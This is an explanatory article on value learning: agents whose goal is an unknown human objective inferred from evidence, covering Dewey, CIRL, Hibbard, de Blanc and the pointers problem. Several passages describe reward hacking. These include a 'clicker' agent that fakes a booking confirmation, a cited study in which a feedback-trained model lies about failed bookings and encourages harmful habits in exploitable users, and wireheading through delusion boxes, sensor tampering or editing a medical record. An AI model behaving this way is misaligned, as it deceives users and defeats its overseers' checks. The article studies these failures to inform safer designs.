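# AI agents whose goal is defined by an unknown human objective

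## Knowing what people want and having it as a goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions to score well on some measure. Its designers usually fix the measure in advance. A chess program gets a point for a win, and a warehouse robot loses points for every minute of delay. Outside games and warehouses, a good measure is hard to specify because people want many things they would never think to write down. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers a very capable system told to cure cancer. Nothing in that instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on.

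Several researchers have therefore proposed agents whose goal is to bring about whatever a certain person wants. The agent does not know at the start what that is and has to infer it from evidence, such as what the person says, buys, corrects or complains about. Daniel Dewey formalized one version, the value learner, in 2011. The vocabulary for describing these agents comes from decision theory and statistics, and one small example introduces most of it.

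### An assistant books a trip

An assistant program has to book a traveller on either a slow, cheap train or a fast, expensive flight. The traveller cares about either money or time, and the assistant does not know which.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If the traveller values money, the train scores 1 and the flight 0. If the traveller values time, the scores swap. The traveller's preference is a latent variable, which means it affects what the agent sees, but the agent never sees it directly. Its usual symbol is θ (theta), and a good name for it is the latent objective.

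Before seeing any evidence, the assistant has a prior, which is the probability it gives each value of θ. Suppose both values have probability 0.5. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The train gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and the flight gets the same, so the assistant has no reason to prefer either.

Then the traveller pays extra for express delivery of a parcel. This goes into the interaction history, written h, which is the full record of what the agent has done and observed. To learn anything from it the assistant needs a likelihood: the probability of that observation if a particular θ were the true one. Suppose a traveller who values time pays for express delivery with probability 0.8, and one who values money does so with probability 0.2. (These two figures have to come from some model of how people choose. For the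 moment they can stand as given.) Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(time | express) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The new probability is called the posterior. The flight now has an expected utility of 0.8 and the train 0.2, so the assistant books the flight.

| | Traveller values money | Traveller values time |
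|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility of the train | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of the flight | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of paying for express delivery | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Posterior after express delivery | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With different numbers the recipe stays the same. The agent chooses the action a that gives the largest value of

Σ_θ P(θ | h) · Σ_o P(o | h, a, θ) · U(o, θ)

where o runs over the possible outcomes. In words: for each candidate objective, work out how well the action would go by that objective's lights, then average over the candidates according to the posterior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, used this recipe for a robot that helps a person stack blocks into one of two shapes. Their robot has a prior over the shapes and a model of how a person with each shape in mind would place the next block. It updates by Bayes' rule and makes the move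 with the highest expected value under the posterior.

An agent that averages over the possible objectives can choose differently from one that acts on its best guess. Suppose the trip has a third option, a moderately fast, mid-priced train worth 0.7 to either kind of traveller. With a 0.6 posterior probability that the traveller values time, the best-guess agent books the flight. The averaging agent expects a value of 0.6 from the flight and 0.7 from the mid-priced train, so it books the train. At 0.8, both agents book the flight.

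The recipe also gives the agent a reason to ask questions, so nobody has to program curiosity in separately. With the posterior at 0.8, booking straight away has an expected score of 0.8. If the traveller would honestly answer "money or time?", the assistant could ask, book the right ticket for certain and score 1. Asking is therefore worth 0.2, minus any annoyance it causes. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made the same observation about their own design, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. The robot has an incentive to learn, and the human to teach, although neither learning nor teaching is specified as an objective.

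### The same belief in two agents

The agent doesn't need to share the person's tastes. A robot that watches someone stumble about the kitchen in the morning can infer that the person wants coffee, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remarked, nobody wants the robot to want coffee. Its objective is always to do well by the person, and learning changes only its beliefs about what that involves.

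Those beliefs are useful for other purposes too. A fare-setting program could arrive at the same 0.8 and respond by raising the price of the flight. Soares made the general point by noting that people understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, yet they do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Similarly, a machine clever enough to work out what its makers intended has no automatic reason to act on it, so they have to build in that goal.

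Compare the assistant with a second agent, which earns a point whenever the traveller clicks "approve" and nothing otherwise. Call it the clicker. It sees the express delivery, applies the same rule and reaches the same posterior. But the quantity it maximizes is

Σ_θ P(θ | h) · P(click | h, a, θ)

Here θ only helps to predict the click. In the assistant's formula θ also appears in U, so how good an outcome is depends on what the traveller wants.

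As long as the traveller approves exactly those bookings that suit them, the two agents behave alike. Both book the flight, and no test on such cases would tell them apart. If the flight sells out, each agent can either book the train and say so, or book nothing and display a false confirmation for the flight. A traveller who values time will approve the false confirmation, so the clicker expects a click with probability 0.8 if it lies and 0.2 if it honestly books the train, and it lies. For the assistant, the false confirmation is worth 0 whatever θ is, because the traveller ends up with no journey, which is assumed to score 0 for everyone. The train is worth 0.2, so the assistant books it. Both agents know the same things about the traveller, and the clicker uses that knowledge to predict that its lie will probably earn a click.

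Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and trained it over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to mark the model down for admitting the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward it for doing so. When only 2% of users were open to this, the model picked them out by cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. It had learned to make fairly sharp inferences about users, and it used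 them to get a thumbs-up. Because language models played the users, the results don't show how often this would happen with real people.

A deployed product provides similar evidence. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, describes users who often gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore scored wordy answers above questions. For the trip-booking assistant, by contrast, a question was worth up to 0.2. The developers decided not to train directly on the signal and kept it as an extra score for ranking candidate replies.

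Not everyone accepts the distinction between the two agents. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates it with an owner who often calls certain actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner, meaning an agent that maximizes a reward signal, would try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner would take the word as a clue to something hidden, and tricking the owner into saying it would only make the word a less reliable clue. One commenter under the notes objected that saying "friendly" is what makes an action a positive example, so a machine that extorts the word has generalized correctly from its data. The reply was that this depends on the machine's model. If, in that model, the owner says the word because an action is good, then forcing the owner to say it does not make the action any better.

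*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers an agent that uses its reward signal to infer the true utility function. The agent's likelihood assumes that the observed reward always equals the true utility of the current state. After seeing a reward r, the agent rules out every utility function that does not assign r to the current state, so the state's average utility under the remaining functions is r. The agent therefore ranks its actions exactly as a plain reward maximizer would and has the same incentive to tamper with its sensor, even though its stated goal is to maximize true utility. Putting θ into the utility function does not help much if the likelihood assumes that every signal is accurate.

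### What the designer has to write down

Any agent that plans needs a model of how its actions lead to outcomes. An agent with a latent objective also needs three things from its designer, and the trip example shows what depends on each.

1. The candidate objectives, that is, the values θ can take and the utility function that goes with each. The assistant has two, money and time. Suppose the traveller is in fact afraid of flying. The assistant sees a string of refused flights, puts them down to thrift, and books a seat on a plane the first time a flight costs less than the train.

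2. The prior. Had the assistant started with a probability of 0.1 for time, the same express delivery would have raised it only to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31, and the assistant would have booked the train.

3. The likelihood, which links what the agent observes to the objective. If the traveller's employer pays for deliveries, travellers of both kinds will choose express equally often and the parcel is no evidence of anything. An assistant that goes on using 0.8 and 0.2 will still arrive at its confident posterior, and nothing in the arithmetic will flag the mistake.

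Everitt and Hutter compared how much the designer must specify for different kinds of agent. A reward maximizer needs no formal specification, since someone only has to give out reward according to how satisfied they are, and this largely explains its appeal. For an agent with a fixed utility function, the designer must write out the whole function. A value learner falls between the two, because its designer can leave the true objective open but must supply the rule that turns observations into probabilities over objectives.

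### Bostrom's envelope

Bostrom illustrates such an agent with a sealed envelope. Someone writes a description of a set of values on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope, and builds an agent whose goal is to maximize the realization of those values. The agent has not read the paper, but it can make reasonable guesses based on what people tend to write. It will think a wish to reduce needless suffering far more probable than a wish to cover every lake in plastic bags. It has good reason to find out more, because almost any set of values is easier to serve once the agent knows what it is. It also has reason to avoid drastic, irreversible steps in the meantime, if it assigns enough probability to values whose realization those steps would ruin.

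The picture assumes that the agent knows which envelope its makers mean, but this is hard to specify. If the goal refers to whatever the paper says at any time, the agent can open the envelope and write in an easier goal. So the goal must refer to the paper as it was at a certain moment, which means the designer has to define time. A wall clock can't provide that definition, because the agent can change the time it shows.

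In practice, the objective isn't written down anywhere, so somebody has to specify what defines it. *Superintelligence 21* lists very different proposals for doing this. Eliezer Yudkowsky would use the concept that people are trying to convey when they talk about friendliness. Paul Christiano would use the values a simulated human would report if given an enormous amount of computing power to reflect with. Bostrom's "Hail Mary" would have the machine adopt whatever AIs elsewhere in the universe value.

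In the general recipe, the likelihood mostly determines whose objective the agent pursues. Inside the booking assistant, θ is only a symbol with two possible values, and it refers to this traveller's wishes because the designer used the figures 0.8 and 0.2 to link it to this traveller's parcels. If the designer linked it to the neighbour's parcels instead, the same program, with the same candidates and prior, would serve the neighbour's wishes on the traveller's trip. Soares argued that in a system that learns its own model of the world, the designer would have to label one part of that model as the operator and write explicit rules for extracting preferences from it. Those rules would have to keep identifying the same person as the system's model of its operator changed from a simple reward function to a changing collection of cells and atoms.

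## Utility over histories and pools of utility functions

Dewey (2011) introduced the value learner in *Learning What to Value*. He started from the formula for an ideal reinforcement learner and made two changes. The first lets the agent have goals other than reward, and the second lets it be unsure which goal is right.

### Reward as the final goal

A reinforcement learner receives its reward as a number in each observation. Suppose it has seen the history h and is considering an action a. Ideally, it would go through every complete history H that could follow, up to the last step of its life, and choose the action with the largest value of

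Σ_H P(H | h, a) · (total reward from now to the end of H)

This is a simplified version of AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it shows what a perfect reinforcement learner would do.

Dewey argued that an agent built to maximise reward has that final goal from the start, rather than picking one up from the people who hand out the rewards. The agent may learn that tidying the house brings reward, but tidying is then only a means. Its owners have to keep arranging the world so that reward arrives only when they get what they want. The agent would get more reward if it could break that arrangement, and the more intelligent it is, the more likely it is to find a way. It wouldn't stop once it succeeded. People who stimulate their own pleasure centres become sated and less active, but this agent would go on acquiring energy, space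 and protection from interference so that nobody could ever cut off the reward.

All this assumes that the agent chooses by the formula. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* questions whether trained systems do. It considers value iteration, which calculates how good each situation is by passing rewards back from the situations that can follow it. If there is a very rewarding drug on the far side of the world, its value eventually reaches the agent's present location, and the agent sets off to get it. But real learning algorithms don't force a learner to try the drug, and a system that tried every action once would soon kill itself. A system trained with rewards may therefore pursue something other than reward. The chat models that learned to lie for a thumbs-up don't settle whether trained systems choose by the formula, because they had received that reward many times during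 training. For the ideal planner in the formula, Dewey's premise is true by definition.

### A utility for the whole history

The first change replaces the total reward with a utility function U of the complete history:

Σ_H P(H | h, a) · U(H)

Dewey called an agent that chooses this way an observation-utility maximizer. The designer supplies U, which can depend on anything in the history. For example, the final goal can be that the traveller arrives on time, provided the designer can write a rule that recognizes an on-time arrival in a record of actions and observations.

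The history contains camera images and messages, but people care about what happens to the traveller. A properly designed U therefore has to estimate from the history how probable each state of the world is, then average the states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. For a booking assistant, U has to estimate how reliable a confirmation email is, and infer from a text message whether someone has arrived in a distant city. U must also distinguish any two outcomes that people value differently and give each a suitable number. The designer therefore has to build much of the agent's understanding of the world into U before the agent has observed anything.

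### Why the agent would leave U alone

Suppose U counts good trips and the assistant can rewrite its own code. If it keeps U, it expects to arrange 10 good trips. If it replaces U with a function that scores every history 1,000, it will have no reason to book anything, so it expects no good trips. The assistant compares the two plans using its present U, which scores them 10 and 0, so it keeps U.

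For this to work, the agent must predict what a rewritten version of itself would do. AIXI cannot do this, because its formula assumes that it will keep maximizing reward for the rest of its life. Dewey therefore had his agents predict their own future decisions the way they predict other events. The agent must also score plans with its current utility function. If it used whichever function it would have at the end, the rewrite would score 1,000 and the agent would rewrite itself.

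The argument also assumes that the agent looks ahead to the end of its life. The discussion under *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's paper, describes a hedonist who only ever cares about the next three years. He takes out a loan due after three years and spends the money on pleasure. Two years later, the debt will fall within the three years he cares about, and he will be too worried about it to enjoy himself. His present self would therefore like to change how his future self thinks. An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead has the same reason to rewrite itself. Practical planners have to stop their search somewhere, so the argument for the ideal agent doesn't automatically apply to them.

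The agent might also leave U unchanged but give it false evidence, for instance by holding a photograph of a happy traveller in front of its camera. Dewey answered that evidence of the tampering would appear in the history, and that a properly designed U would then discount the camera's images. He used a similar argument to conclude that the agent would not falsify its memories. The camera argument works only if the tampering leaves a trace that U can detect. The memory argument depends on H being what actually happened, because if H were only what the agent remembers at the end, the agent could increase its utility by creating false memories.

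Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, doubted that U could recognize tampering well enough. U is a function of the history, so it depends only on what the agent can see. It can penalize actions that look like tampering, but the penalty would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any gap. The delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent choose its own observations, poses the same problem. Mennen proposed making utility depend on the program that generates the world and on the agent's actions.

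Curt Welch raised an objection in *Learning What to Value*, a Usenet thread that Tyler (2011) had started to discuss a draft of Dewey's paper. He argued that any machine of this kind must contain hardware that calculates the expected value and hardware that chooses actions to maximize it. The calculating hardware then plays the role of the reward signal, he said, and a clever enough machine will find that it can tamper with that hardware. Tyler replied that a designer can build the goal into an agent that contains its own evaluator, whereas a reinforcement learner has to work out the goal from its rewards. But he agreed that machines like this were likely to tamper with themselves unless their designers took special care.

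On another forum, Dewey replied that the agent judges each plan with its present evaluator, which gives a low score to a plan for rigging the evaluator. It does not try to make its future evaluator produce a high number. This is a good answer to Welch's objection if the agent chooses actions as the formula prescribes, but the objection stands if the agent instead learns to repeat whatever came before a high reading.

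### A pool of utility functions

Writing out U in full gives up the main convenience of reinforcement learning, and the second change recovers some of it. The designer supplies a pool of possible utility functions, together with a rule, P2, that gives the probability of each one after any complete history. The agent then maximizes

Σ_H P1(H | h, a) · Σ_U U(H) · P2(U | H)

P1 is the probability of each complete history, as before. The inner sum is the average over candidate objectives from the trip example, and each U corresponds to one value of θ.

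The probabilities in P2 depend on the complete history H, including evidence that the agent has not yet seen. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why this matters with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose both are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and checking where the customer is subtracts 0.1. Under Dewey's formula, a history that includes the check also includes the answer. If the answer is "at home", P2 gives a probability of 1 to the utility function that favours delivery to the home. Checking first is then worth 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the drone checks. If it instead scored every plan with its present probabilities, either destination would be worth 0.5, whatever it found out on the way. Checking would only reduce this to 0.4, so the drone would guess.

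Soares described what can go wrong when a learning system rates outcomes by its current values. Suppose it currently rates mechanical dolls that imitate happy people highly, and it predicts that further training would lower that rating. It may then remove its own learning mechanism to keep making dolls. In Dewey's formula, the score already accounts for the expected correction, provided that under P2 the training data counts as evidence against the dolls.

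P1 and P2 have similar notation, but the agent can correct only P1 from experience. If P1 predicts rain and the day is dry, the agent can see the error and adjust. It never observes the true U, so it cannot check P2 in the same way. Suppose a traveller writes "thanks, perfect" after every booking. One designer's P2 treats this as strong evidence that the bookings were good, while another's treats it as politeness. Two agents with these rules could predict the traveller's messages equally well and still disagree about what the traveller wants. More messages wouldn't settle this, because each agent would interpret them with its own P2.

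Dewey stated that designing this distribution means specifying which interactions count as evidence about goals. The designer therefore has to write P2, the link between observation and objective, by hand. P2 combines the prior and the likelihood from the trip example, and a bad choice can make the whole design fail, as Everitt and Hutter showed with their learner that trusted every reward. Dewey called the design of P2 and the pool "crucial and nontrivial" but did not say how to choose them. He claimed that the agent cannot purposely raise or lower the probability of any utility function as long as P2 obeys the axioms of probability, but this requires further conditions.

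The pool also saves the designer less work than it seems to. The designer no longer has to decide which candidate U is right, but still has to write them all. Each candidate is a function of the history, so it must include a way to assess the sensors and infer distant events, just as a single U would.

There is also a simple way to turn a value learner back into an observation-utility maximizer, as *Value learners & wireheading* points out. Define

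V(H) = Σ_U U(H) · P2(U | H)

Because V depends only on the history, an observation-utility maximizer with V as its utility function would make the same choices as the value learner. The value learner is uncertain about U, but V is fixed from the start. The argument that an agent would leave U alone therefore applies to V, with the same premises. If P2 is wrong, the agent has no more reason to correct it than an observation-utility maximizer has to correct a badly written U.

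### Any agent fits the definition

An earlier draft of Dewey's paper included a short proof, omitted from the published version, that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximizer. Let A(h) be the action some agent takes after history h. Define U(H) as 1 if every action in H is the one A would have taken, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes U behaves exactly like A.

For a reinforcement learner, the construction is even simpler, because U(H) can be the total reward in H. The clicker in the trip example is also an observation-utility maximizer, with a U that counts clicks. An agent can therefore be an observation-utility maximizer and still behave in the way Dewey wanted to avoid.

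One forum commenter used the proof to argue that humans have utility functions, since any computable agent does. Another called the result a Texas sharpshooter's utility function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Someone must first run A to find out which action gets a 1. The utility therefore plays no part in the choice, and an observer can't use it to predict anything. The first commenter replied that the constructed agent still assigns utilities to its possible actions and takes the action with the highest one, even if the agent contains a copy of A.

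In a related exchange, a commenter imagined an agent that repeatedly chooses between A and B, B and C, or C and A, and argued that no utilities for A, B and C would reproduce its choices. This is true if the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The reply was that utility can depend on past experience as well as on the item chosen. For example, someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich might prefer jam next. Choosing C over A and choosing C over B are parts of different histories, so they can have different utilities, and some assignment of utilities to histories will reproduce the agent's choices.

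The proof is correct, but it leaves out the sharpshooter objection's point that a U worked out from an agent's behaviour only describes that behaviour again. U can be used to predict what the agent will do, including whether it will tamper with its sensors, if a designer writes it down before knowing how the agent will behave. An agent that rewrites its code at every opportunity also fits the definition, with a U that gives 1 to doing so. The claim that an agent will leave its utility function alone must therefore rest on what its particular U rewards. In the forum discussion, Dewey himself made an exception for utility functions that directly value self-alteration.

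### AIXI with general utility functions

Dewey gave his agents a finite lifespan and didn't specify P1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies what happens when AIXI, which has no fixed lifespan and a definite P1, gets a general utility function. AIXI considers a vast class of computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones, halving an environment's weight for each additional bit in its shortest description.

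They proved that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Roughly, this means that a long enough beginning of a history almost determines its utility, whatever happens afterwards. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. They gave the example of an agent with a button that gives utility 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting another step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* had given essentially the same example and suggested that the agent choose a policy that comes within some tiny amount of the upper limit of achievable utility, and then stick to it.

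The result also applies to a value learner if V is continuous, which restricts how P2 can depend on evidence. Suppose that, under P2, a traveller never complaining is conclusive proof of one objective, but a single complaint, however late, is proof of another. Then no finite period without complaints comes close to settling which objective is the true one. V may not be continuous in that case, and the proof no longer guarantees a best policy.

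Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. No algorithm can identify and remove all of them, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. A common interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, in which case the utility function must assign a value to histories that end early. Wyeth and Hutter argued that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as complete ignorance about what happens next. They evaluated this case with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that here assumes the worst possible continuation.

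Whether the end of the interaction means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one example, a safe action always pays 1. A risky action pays 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the payment arrives. Payments at step t are multiplied by 1/2^t, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the end means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, so the agent should choose the safe action. If the end means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, which still pays 1 at every step because that is the smallest reward in this environment. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent should choose it.

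The ignorance interpretation has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, getting ever closer without overshooting, then a program can also approximate the agent's expected utility from below. Under the death interpretation this can fail, for example when rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledged that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they left open whether a better rule exists for distributing the missing probability.

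## Utility computed from a learned model of the world

In Dewey's approach, the designer has to write utility functions that infer what happened to the traveller from a record of images and messages. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed leaving that inference to the agent. The agent first learns a model of the world from its history. The designer then defines utility by the state of things in the model rather than by what the agent sees.

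### The delusion box

Hibbard wanted to solve a problem that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had posed in 2011. At each step, an agent with their delusion box chooses an ordinary action and a rule d for altering what it sees. If the world produces the observation o, the agent receives d(o). An agent whose reward arrives as part of its observations can pick a rule that turns every observation into one with the maximum reward.

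Suppose the maximum is 1 per step, and the agent averages 0.6 when it works honestly. The agent assigns probability p to the box existing. Trying to use the box is then worth at least p. Working honestly is worth at most 0.6p + (1 − p), because honest work yields at most 1 in a world without a box. At p = 0.5, these bounds are 0.5 and 0.8, so the agent may well work honestly. At p = 0.9, they are 0.9 and 0.64, so it will try to use the box. The agent can experiment until p is as close to 1 as it likes, and then it will use the box.

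Ring and Orseau made similar arguments about agents that seek a goal defined by their observations and agents that try to predict their next observation. They found an exception in an agent that seeks out histories it had thought improbable, but few designers want an agent to do that.

Hibbard based his solution on the way his own mind worked. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he wanted them to be happy. If he watched a film on television, he would use its false observations to update his picture of a make-believe world, not the real one he cared about.

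### First a model, then a score

The agent's candidate models are programs that take in its actions and produce observations, perhaps with an element of chance. Each program q gives the history h a probability P(h | q). Its prior halves with every extra bit of length, as in AIXI. The agent adopts the program q* with the largest value of

P(h | q) · 2^(−length of q)

In Hibbard's illustration, a program produces the observation 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A second program that tosses a fair coin each time would give the sequence a probability of 0.125. If the coin program is two bits shorter, its prior is four times as large, so the agent adopts it. After ten observations, eight of them 1s, the first program gives the history about seven times the probability that the coin program does. This outweighs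 the coin program's larger prior, so the agent switches to the first program.

The adopted program has internal states that the agent never sees. Writing z for a history of those states, the utility of h is

U(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q*) · u(h, z)

The designer supplies u, which scores the states in the model. If u is 1 when the traveller has arrived and 0 otherwise, and the probability of arrival under the model is 0.9, the history scores 0.9. The utility U is still a function of the history, so this agent is an observation-utility maximizer in Dewey's sense. But the agent now uses the learned model to infer arrivals from confirmation emails, and this inference can improve with experience.

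The formula uses only the most probable model, so the agent ignores any other model, even one that is nearly as probable. The assistant that booked a flight on its best guess did the same when it ignored the chance that the traveller was somewhere else. The agent also can't calculate U at the start, because it doesn't yet have a useful model. Hibbard therefore gave it a temporary utility function that rewards learning about the world, and had it switch to the real one once its predictions were good enough. He thought it should keep learning after the switch in most real settings.

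### Watching a light

Hibbard's second example is a simple guessing game. On every fourth step, a fair coin flip determines whether a light is on or off, and on the other three steps the light stays as it was. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the light's next state. It watches the light through a camera, but at any step it can replace the camera's image with one it chooses.

An agent that keeps watching guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the coin-toss step, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it constantly fed itself false images, it would lose track of the light at the next toss and average 0.5 from then on. The agent therefore chooses to keep watching. If its utility function instead compared its guesses with the image, the agent would show itself a picture of a lit lamp, guess "on" every time and score 1.

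This requires the model to treat the light and the image as separate. The agent can discover that they are separate during training by blocking the camera for a step or two. When it stops, the image goes back to what it was before, so something outside the image must have kept the light's state. Once the model separates the two, the designer's description of the target, "the environment variable that is observed", matches the light.

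The agent needs to see the light, however, only when the coin has just set it. It could fill the other three steps with false images and still average 0.875. Hibbard conceded that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it gains nothing from further observations. He also said that he had shown his result by two examples and had not proved it for any broad class of agents.

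The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepted this but thought an agent with an inaccurate model would have simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

### Matching a description to a model

The designer must write u before the agent has learned anything, so u has to refer to parts of a model that doesn't exist yet. How well this can work depends on what the designer knows about the world, and Hibbard distinguished three cases:

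1. The designer knows the world completely, as in chess. The model can go into the program from the start, and u can refer to it directly.

2. The designer knows some things about the world but can't write a full model of it. The physical world is like this. The designer can give the agent descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that fits.

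3. The designer knows nothing about the world. There is then nothing to describe, and the method fails.

Hibbard argued that other designs do no better in the third case. A reward signal is useful only if the designer knows that it will accurately indicate what the agent should do, even though such a signal appears to require no knowledge of the world.

Hibbard's example of a description is a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find John Smith in its model, and then his health. Hibbard assumed that algorithms for this would be available, pointing to research on recognizing people and objects, but did not work one out. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case something fits later. He noted that several things might fit but gave no rule for choosing between them. He expected that designers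 would know enough about the world to write descriptions that work.

If the description matches several things in the model, the result could be worse than if it matched nothing. Suppose a hospital agent's model contains both John Smith and his medical record. The record has his name, address, photograph and a field for his state of health, so it may well match the description better than the man does. An agent that settles on the record can bring its utility to 1 by editing a file. It has no use for a delusion box, and it will take care to observe the file accurately. The designer could instead treat each match as a candidate objective, as in Dewey's pool of utility functions, but would then need a rule like P2 to set the probabilities.

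Hibbard's design has a known objective, which is for John Smith to be healthy. A designer who wants the agent to pursue whatever John Smith wants needs a description of his wants that will match the right thing in the model. Wants are harder to describe than a person, who can be identified from a photograph.

### When the model changes

Even after an agent's goal has been matched to something in its model, the agent may learn a better model that lacks that thing. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. He imagined an agent that learns classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics. Atoms are not basic objects in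 that theory, and the new model may not include them at all, which would leave the agent unable to score anything.

De Blanc's remedy is a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several old states with probabilities. The agent scores a new state by translating it and applying the old utility function:

U_new(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) · U_old(r)

where r runs over the old states. To find φ, the agent looks for the translation that makes the two models agree best. It takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the answer back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent would see, and both tests should work in the other direction too. A search program then adjusts the translations until the total disagreement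 is as small as it can make it.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and the new middle place about half to the old second place and half to the old third. The right-hand end of the new corridor scored 1 and everywhere else scored 0, as most people would expect.

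The goal in this example was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at the end. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would give the second place in the new corridor a score of 1 and the middle a score of 0.503. The agent would then consider the middle about as good as an even chance of reaching its goal. The 0.503 comes entirely from the criterion for matching the models, and nothing in the original goal supports it.

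De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and would need too much computation for large ones. He hoped to start a discussion, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent has both models in front of it. A machine that is supposed to serve a person has only its own, while the person's goals refer to things in the person's model, which nobody can read. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020), an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes this the main conceptual obstacle to building machines that do what people want. Its argument has four premises:

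1. People care about the state of the world, including parts they will never see. Someone can want strangers to be happy.

2. Nobody thinks about the world atom by atom. People care about other people, trees and cars, which they infer from their senses. In a formal model of a person, these things are latent variables in the person's own model of the world, and the person's utility is a function of them.

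3. People care about what is really the case, and not about their own estimate of it. Suppose someone pays to have their name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft that is leaving the solar system. If an engineer removes the plaque just before launch, the customer will probably never find out, but the customer has still not got what they wanted.

4. A person's model can be wrong about what the world contains. Somebody may want ghosts to be happy.

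The first three premises imply that the machine should aim at the real state of the things the person cares about, but the fourth implies that there may be no such state. A machine that plans with the person's model adopts the person's mistakes and predicts badly, but if it plans with its own model, the person's utility function may have nothing in that model to evaluate.

In one of the essay's examples, a machine learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide. People rank a few of them low because the pictures include news coverage of mass graves. The pictures of the others don't show the genocide, so people rank those worlds as if nothing were wrong. The machine may infer that people want genocides to stay out of the news, because it has learned what affects their estimate of how good a world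 is.

Asking people to rank the machine's possible actions does not avoid this problem. They would have to predict all the consequences of each action, and their models of the world may be too inaccurate for that. Their models may not even be able to represent some actions, just as a medieval farmer's model could not have represented genetic engineering.

Someone who stops believing in ghosts may want time to work out what they now want, even if a machine could predict the answer. The ghosts are still the easiest part of the argument to dismiss, because if there are none, then none is unhappy, and a person's other beliefs and wishes often already determine what they would want on finding out. Suppose, though, that a woman keeps her promises because she thinks her dead grandparents are watching. A good enough model of her could predict how she would react to learning otherwise. She might not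 trust that reaction, and might want time and advice before anybody acted on it. If a machine simply predicts her new wishes and acts on them, it settles a question she would have wanted to think about.

Hibbard's matching problem remains even if the machine's model contains everything that people care about. A capable machine will know what people mean by "happy" or "tree", so its model will probably contain the right variables. But the clicker knew as much about the traveller as the assistant did, so knowledge alone doesn't give a machine the right goal. The designer still has to define the goal in terms of the right variable, and feedback alone may pick out a different variable that predicts the feedback equally well.

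### Whose model should the machine use?

A reviewer commenting under *The Pointers Problem* found the question important but close to de Blanc's, and thought the essay had left out that people learn. The reviewer argued that somebody who expects to revise their picture of the world must already have goals that make sense in more than one picture. In the reviewer's sketch of how this could work, a person has a coarse model that leaves most of the detail open, and their rewards are defined on its states. Every detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map from its own states to states of the coarse model, and each detailed state gets the reward of the coarse state it maps to.

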